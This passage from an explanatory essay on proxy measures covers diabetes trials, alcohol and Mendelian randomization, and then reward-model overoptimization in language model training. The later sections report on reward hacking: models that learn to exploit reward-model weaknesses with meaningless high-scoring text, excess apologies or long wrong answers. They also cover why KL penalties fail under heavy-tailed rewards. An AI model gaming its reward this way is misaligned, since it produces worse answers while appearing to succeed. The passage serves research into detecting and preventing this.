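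This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody assigned patients to *reach* a particular level. Suppose 40% of patients are hard to treat and have a 6% risk of dying during the trial, while the other 60% respond easily and have a 2.7% risk. Under standard treatment, everyone's HbA1c stays above 7% and 4% of patients die. Under intensive treatment, only the easy patients get below 7%, and suppose the low glucose raises their risk of dying to 4.3%. In total, 5% of patients die, about the same as in ACCORD.

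Patients can also be compared by the level they reached. In the intensive group, 6% of those above 7% die, compared with 4% in the standard group. Those below 7% have a death rate of 4.3%, almost the same as under standard treatment. The harm seems to fall on patients whose glucose stayed high, although in this example all of it came from low glucose. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Comparing patients with and without hypoglycaemia has a similar problem because hypoglycaemia, like the level reached, is determined after random assignment.

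Together, the trials suggest that ACCORD's way of reaching a low HbA1c did more harm than the low HbA1c itself. A direct test would give patients the same HbA1c target and randomly assign them to different drugs or speeds of reduction.

### Alcohol: a reversal that may not exist

Researchers have often plotted health risks against how much alcohol people say they drink, but they lack a trial. The curve is often shaped like a J or a U, with light drinkers doing better than both heavy drinkers and non-drinkers. In *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, Millwood, Walters and colleagues (2019) found that Chinese men who reported drinking about 100 g of alcohol a week, or one to two drinks a day, had fewer strokes and heart attacks than non-drinkers.

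The trouble is that people may stop drinking because they are ill. Suppose that alcohol only does harm. The risk of dying within ten years is 5% for healthy people who do not drink, and each daily drink adds half a percentage point. If one in five non-drinkers gave up alcohol because of an illness and has a risk of 15%, non-drinkers as a whole have a risk of

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%,

the same as people who have four drinks a day. Those who have one drink a day have a risk of only 5.5% and seem to benefit from it. The curve bends because the mix of people changes at zero.

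Illness can also reduce drinking before anyone has diagnosed it. In *Alcohol Use and Risk of Dementia in Diverse Populations*, Topiwala, Levey and colleagues (2026) found a U-shaped curve between alcohol use and dementia risk among 559,559 American and British adults. But people who later developed dementia had already cut down on alcohol more than others. Some of them would have counted as light drinkers or non-drinkers because cognitive decline had led them to drink less.

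*Mendelian randomization* uses genes as a partial substitute for random assignment. People inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene more or less at random, and later illness cannot change which copies they inherited. Some variants affect how much people drink. One that is common in East Asia slows the breakdown of acetaldehyde, a toxic product of alcohol. Drinking then causes flushing and discomfort, so people with the variant drink much less.

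Millwood and colleagues used this variant and a second one to sort Chinese men into groups whose average intake ranged from 4 to 256 g a week. The U shape disappeared, and the risk of stroke rose throughout the range. For each additional 280 g a week, or about four drinks a day, strokes from bleeding in the brain were 58% more common and strokes from blocked arteries were 27% more common. Heart attack risk had no clear relationship with intake.

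Women served as a check because only 2% of them drank in most weeks. If the variants affected stroke other than through alcohol, the effect should have appeared in women too, but it did not.

*Alcohol consumption and the risk of all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Kassaw, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 278,093 white British adults, using 94 genetic variants that each have a small effect on drinking. *A Mendelian randomization study of alcohol use and cardiometabolic disease risk* applied it to American veterans.

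| Study and outcome | Curve for reported drinking | Result for genetically predicted drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Millwood and colleagues, stroke | U | Risk rises throughout |
| Millwood and colleagues, heart attack | U | No clear association |
| Kassaw and colleagues, death from any cause | J | 27% higher odds per additional 8 g a day |
| Topiwala and colleagues, dementia | U | 15% higher odds per SD of log intake |
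| *A Mendelian randomization study*, coronary heart disease | U | No association |

The genetic results could still hide a benefit of light drinking. Thelle and Grønbæk (2024), in *Alcohol*, suggest that such studies may fail to identify low intake. One reason is that genes predict a group's average intake, and a group with a low average can include heavy drinkers. Suppose light drinkers (100 g a week) have one death fewer per hundred people than non-drinkers, and heavy drinkers (400 g) have three more. If 10% of a group drink lightly and 10% heavily, the average intake is 50 g and the group has 0.2 extra deaths per hundred. If both shares are 20%, the average is 100 g with 0.4 extra deaths, and at 40% each it is 200 g with 0.8. The group averages form a straight line, even though light drinking reduces deaths in this example.

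Kassaw and colleagues reduced this problem by also using each person's reported intake. They grouped people with similar genetic scores, then ranked the members of each group by how much they drank. They combined people with similar ranks from every group into 25 strata, from the lightest drinkers to the heaviest, each with a mix of genetic scores. They then estimated the effect of drinking a little more within each stratum and found no sign that it reversed among light drinkers. An earlier genetic study had found a curve, but its method assumed that the variants change everyone's drinking by the same amount. Kassaw and colleagues showed that the variants change heavy drinkers' intake more.

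Failing to detect a curve is weaker evidence than showing that the relationship is a straight line, and the study could have missed small benefits. If the odds of dying during the study rose 27% for each 8 g of alcohol a day, someone with the sample's average intake of 18 g a day would have about 1.7 times a non-drinker's odds. That is a large increase, and some of it may reflect other effects of the genes, which were also linked to smoking and poverty, although adjusting for these made little difference. Only about 5% of the people invited joined the database from which the sample came.

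The evidence is also mixed. In *Alcohol consumption and risk of cancer*, genetically predicted drinking was associated with lower rates of kidney cancer and several other cancers, though the researchers treat this result with caution. *Alcohol Intake and Incidence of Heart Failure and Its Subtypes*, which compares veterans by reported drinking, again finds a J-shaped relationship and interprets it as a protective effect. It does not use genetic data, so ill people who stop drinking could explain its result.

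For stroke and dementia, the genetic studies make it likely that most of the apparent benefit comes from differences between light drinkers and abstainers. For heart attacks, the question is open. If the relationship is smooth, the Chinese estimate for 100 g a week is compatible with a range from about 8% fewer heart attacks to 6% more.

A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people to abstain or to have one drink a day, but Kassaw and colleagues knew of no published trial on drinking and mortality, and a 2026 review, *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages*, still calls it "the missing trial". It would have to be very large. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction takes about

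4 × 2.80² / (ln 0.9)² ≈ 2,800

heart attacks. ACCORD recorded 723 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined, in more than 10,000 people chosen for their high risk.

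## AI systems trained against a learned reward

Nobody can write down a formula for how good an answer to an arbitrary question is, so developers of AI language models train a *reward model* on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then optimize a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, using the score as a proxy for the target, people's judgment.

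Developers commonly optimize in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In *reinforcement learning*, they repeatedly adjust the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers had often noticed that too much optimization makes answers worse, but measuring this takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They could then track the proxy and gold scores as optimization increased.

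"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures optimization by the distance d between the optimized language model and its starting point, where d is the square root of the *KL divergence*. To calculate the KL divergence, divide each answer's probability under the optimized model by its probability under the starting model, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the optimized model's answers. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

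The gold score, counted from the starting model's average, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. The best-of-n formula has the same shape as the bus company's revenue curve and peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), though it probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to 60,000.

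### Can noise explain the fall?

Gao and colleagues used this result to test whether noise in the reward model could be the only problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error.
2. Suppose also that gold scores are normally distributed, and that the error is either normal or confined to a narrow range.
3. The expected gold score then rises with the proxy score. The slope is the gold score's share of the proxy's variance, exactly if the error is normal and approximately if it is narrowly bounded.
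4. In the experiments, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Noise of that kind therefore cannot be the whole cause. Either the errors have some other distribution, or something besides regressional Goodhart is involved. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall is extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. They attribute the β term mostly to such failures, and identify the regressional shortfall with the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score.

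The argument is sound, but it assumes more than it needs to about the distribution of gold scores. If the error is normal and independent, the expected gold score rises with the proxy however gold scores are distributed. This is reassuring because *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that a newer gold model's scores on four prompts were skewed toward low values.

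The assumptions about the error matter much more. A bounded error is safe if it never exceeds one SD of the gold score, but a larger one can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example of a target plus or minus 10. Independent heavy-tailed errors can cancel the gains from selection without any new regime, and a mixture of small and large normal errors can nearly cancel them over a realistic range, as with the misread answer sheets. It is therefore plausible that β reflects extremal failure, but the formulas alone do not establish this.

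If the errors are independent of the gold score, best-of-n sampling cannot push the average gold score below its starting level, however the errors are distributed, because a better answer is at least as likely to be picked as a worse one. A fall below that level would rule out independent error as the full explanation. The best-of-n formula predicts such a fall beyond twice the distance at which the gold score peaks. This is hard to check because, if the peak came at n = 1,000, the gold score would return to its starting level only at an n of about 50 billion.

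### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails are a realistic explanation by examining two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model and the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text were both approximately normal. Starling's scores for random text had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the evidence on whether they were truly heavy-tailed was ambiguous.

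They also searched for text that Starling scored very highly. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would score only about 0.02 higher on average. Its KL divergence from the original model would be 13.35, the same as from picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers.

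These tests measured the tails of the scores rather than the errors, but light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the theorem on thin tails suggests that harder optimization should keep helping. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on quality, so that the answers with the most inflated scores tended to be bad ones. They also allow that the OpenAI reward models used in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too, since a sample of 16,000 answers reveals little about errors that affect one answer in a million.

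Dependence can do damage even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with an SD of 1. Answers within one SD of average have normal errors with an SD of 2, and all other answers are scored perfectly. Average quality above a cut-off peaks at 0.74, for a cut-off of about 1.1, and falls to 0.32 for a cut-off of 4, because almost all the highest scores belong to middling answers with lucky errors. (The paper gives the limit as 0 for ever higher cut-offs. In fact the average slowly climbs toward 1, because the best of the middling answers need the least luck.)

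### What heavy tails do to a KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the language model and its starting version. They hope this keeps the model's answers in the range where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if scores are heavy-tailed. A language model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence close to zero, while its answers are on average no better than before training.

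When scores are heavy-tailed, a trained model can raise its average score while staying close to the starting model by very occasionally giving an extremely high-scoring answer. Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. If scores were normal with an SD of 1, raising that chance to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 500.

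If errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise indefinitely. This guarantee does not apply when the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested this by making a reward model's scores heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of the answers. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed. When they replaced the KL penalty with one based on *Rényi divergence*, which more heavily penalizes making any particular answer much more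 likely, the rating rose and then levelled off.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of answers, so it would have picked the same ones before and after the transformation. The collapse came from training that optimized for a few enormous scores, and therefore did not require the reward model to become any worse at telling good answers from bad.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a language model to find any text, meaningful or not, that a reward model scored highly. The scores became heavy-tailed during training, as the language model found the reward model's weaknesses. Light-tailed scores on ordinary answers therefore don't guarantee light-tailed scores on the answers that optimization finds.

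### Failure outside the training data

The optimization method affects how far answers stray from what the starting model would usually write. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes every answer, so the relationship between score and quality stays the same, and a larger n only selects for higher scores. Quality can still fall as scores rise where the reward model had few training examples. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which can then produce text that the starting model would almost never write.

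Reward models can give high scores to bad answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a long answer with many steps of mathematical reasoning scored higher than 99.8% of answers, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. A separate measure of familiarity flagged it as unlike the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favor apologies. The language model trained with it apologized more and more until training collapsed.

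Errors like these differ from a bad scan, because scoring the same answer again gives the same score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, such as length. If the two are correlated in the training comparisons, the reward predicts people's choices well. If they are no longer correlated in the answers people later receive, optimizing the reward can lower the share of acceptable answers. The weights stay the same, and only the relationship between the feature and acceptability changes.

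These cases establish that such failures happen, but they do not show how much of a typical decline they cause.

### How much optimization the data can support

The 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues asks how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of comparison data. In their theoretical model, gold scores are normal and the gain over the starting model is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

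where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. Even a perfect reading of the data cannot beat the best of those, and the highest of N normal draws is only about √(2 ln N) SDs above average.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Proxy reward models trained on these comparisons were each used to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the formula a + b × √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) explained 99.0%, and one with M explained only 57%. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons,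 would raise it by only 40%.

A limit of this kind can arise without any change in the relationship at extreme scores. In the theoretical model, an ideal reward model gives every answer its expected quality given the data, so further optimization eventually stops helping but never does harm. Quality falls only if the reward model overrates some answers. Overoptimization does not require inconsistent labels, since the labels in the main experiment were perfectly consistent. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the same formula still explained about 95% of the variation. They set out to measure the effect of overoptimization and left its mechanism open.

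### A reversal between two linear rewards

The true reward can also fall when nothing is noisy or unfamiliar. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent moves around in. They optimized proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated one, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs.

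One explanation is geometric. An agent's behavior can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and both the proxy and the true reward are weighted sums of those frequencies. The weights never change, but only some combinations of frequencies are possible. Once optimization reaches a limit of the possible combinations, it has to change direction to keep raising the proxy, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

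For example, suppose a cleaning robot has eight hours to divide between vacuuming and dusting. The proxy gives two points for each hour of vacuuming and one for each hour of dusting, while the owner's true reward gives one for vacuuming and two for dusting. Starting from no work, the most direct way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of vacuuming for every hour of dusting. This also raises the true reward, which reaches 10.7 when the eight hours are full. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing dusting with vacuuming, which lowers the true reward until it reaches 8 when the robot only vacuums.

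Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a stopping rule, which requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions in the space of behaviors. Optimization stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times its rate without limits. For the robot, the angle is 37°, whose sine is 0.6. When the day is full, the rate drops to 0.32 of its original value, so the rule stops the robot at a true reward of 10.7. If the owner knew the angle was below 18°, the rule would let the robot continue, because swapping could then do no harm.

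In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall. But it is designed to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle, so it often stops while the actual one is still rising. This lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the assumed bound on the angle is too small, the rule may not prevent the fall.

### A more accurate reward model

If noise is the problem, the natural remedy is a more accurate reward model. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as reward models grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparison data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons.

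*CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, notes that a reward model can be accurate overall and still give poor results after optimization. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why, using a model in which the proxy ranks answers in a different order from their true quality. As optimization increases, errors among the highest-scoring answers come to matter far more than errors elsewhere.

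Suppose one reward model ranks the worse half of answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half, and another ranks the better half correctly but reverses the order of the worse half. Both models' scores have a correlation of 0.75 with true quality. Under the formula, as optimization increases, the chance that an optimized answer beats one from the starting model rises from 50% to about 63% with the first reward model, then falls back toward 50%. With the second, it rises toward 100%.

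### Data from the extreme region

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, it needs examples of them. *Chasing the Tail* tests this with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that another AI model checks one by one. The researchers collected pairs of excellent answers from stronger language models and refined the rubrics by asking what distinguished the two answers in each pair. Among high-quality answers, the rubrics' agreement with an AI judge's preferences rose from 40% to 48%, with ties counted as wrong. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 22% to 34%. Performance still declined eventually, but much later in training. The same AI model wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the gains partly reflect its own preferences, although scores on a separate medical benchmark also improved.

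Rubrics alone do not prevent the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical rubrics reached 31.2% on a different medical test after about 240 training steps. Its score on that test then fell while its training score rose to 72%.

Developers can also collect new human judgments on the optimized model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances from each round add up, the reinforcement learning formula implies that k rounds make the peak k times as far out and k times as high. Gao and colleagues warn that this can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they expect retraining to leave the regressional shortfall unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows the decline but that each round helps less than the one before.

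### Stopping early

Stopping early works whatever causes the decline, provided developers know when to stop. If they can collect occasional human judgments, they can watch for the peak directly. A KL penalty is a cruder way to stop. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given KL divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

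Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons then justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence, or roughly twice as many answers in best-of-n sampling. Developers still have to find the limit's starting value by experiment.

Like quantilization, all these limits give up some good answers to avoid bad ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* is more selective, since it lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers instead of limiting all optimization. In its example, a short, correct answer in the usual format looked familiar, while the long, wrong one did not. But an unusually good answer may look unfamiliar too.
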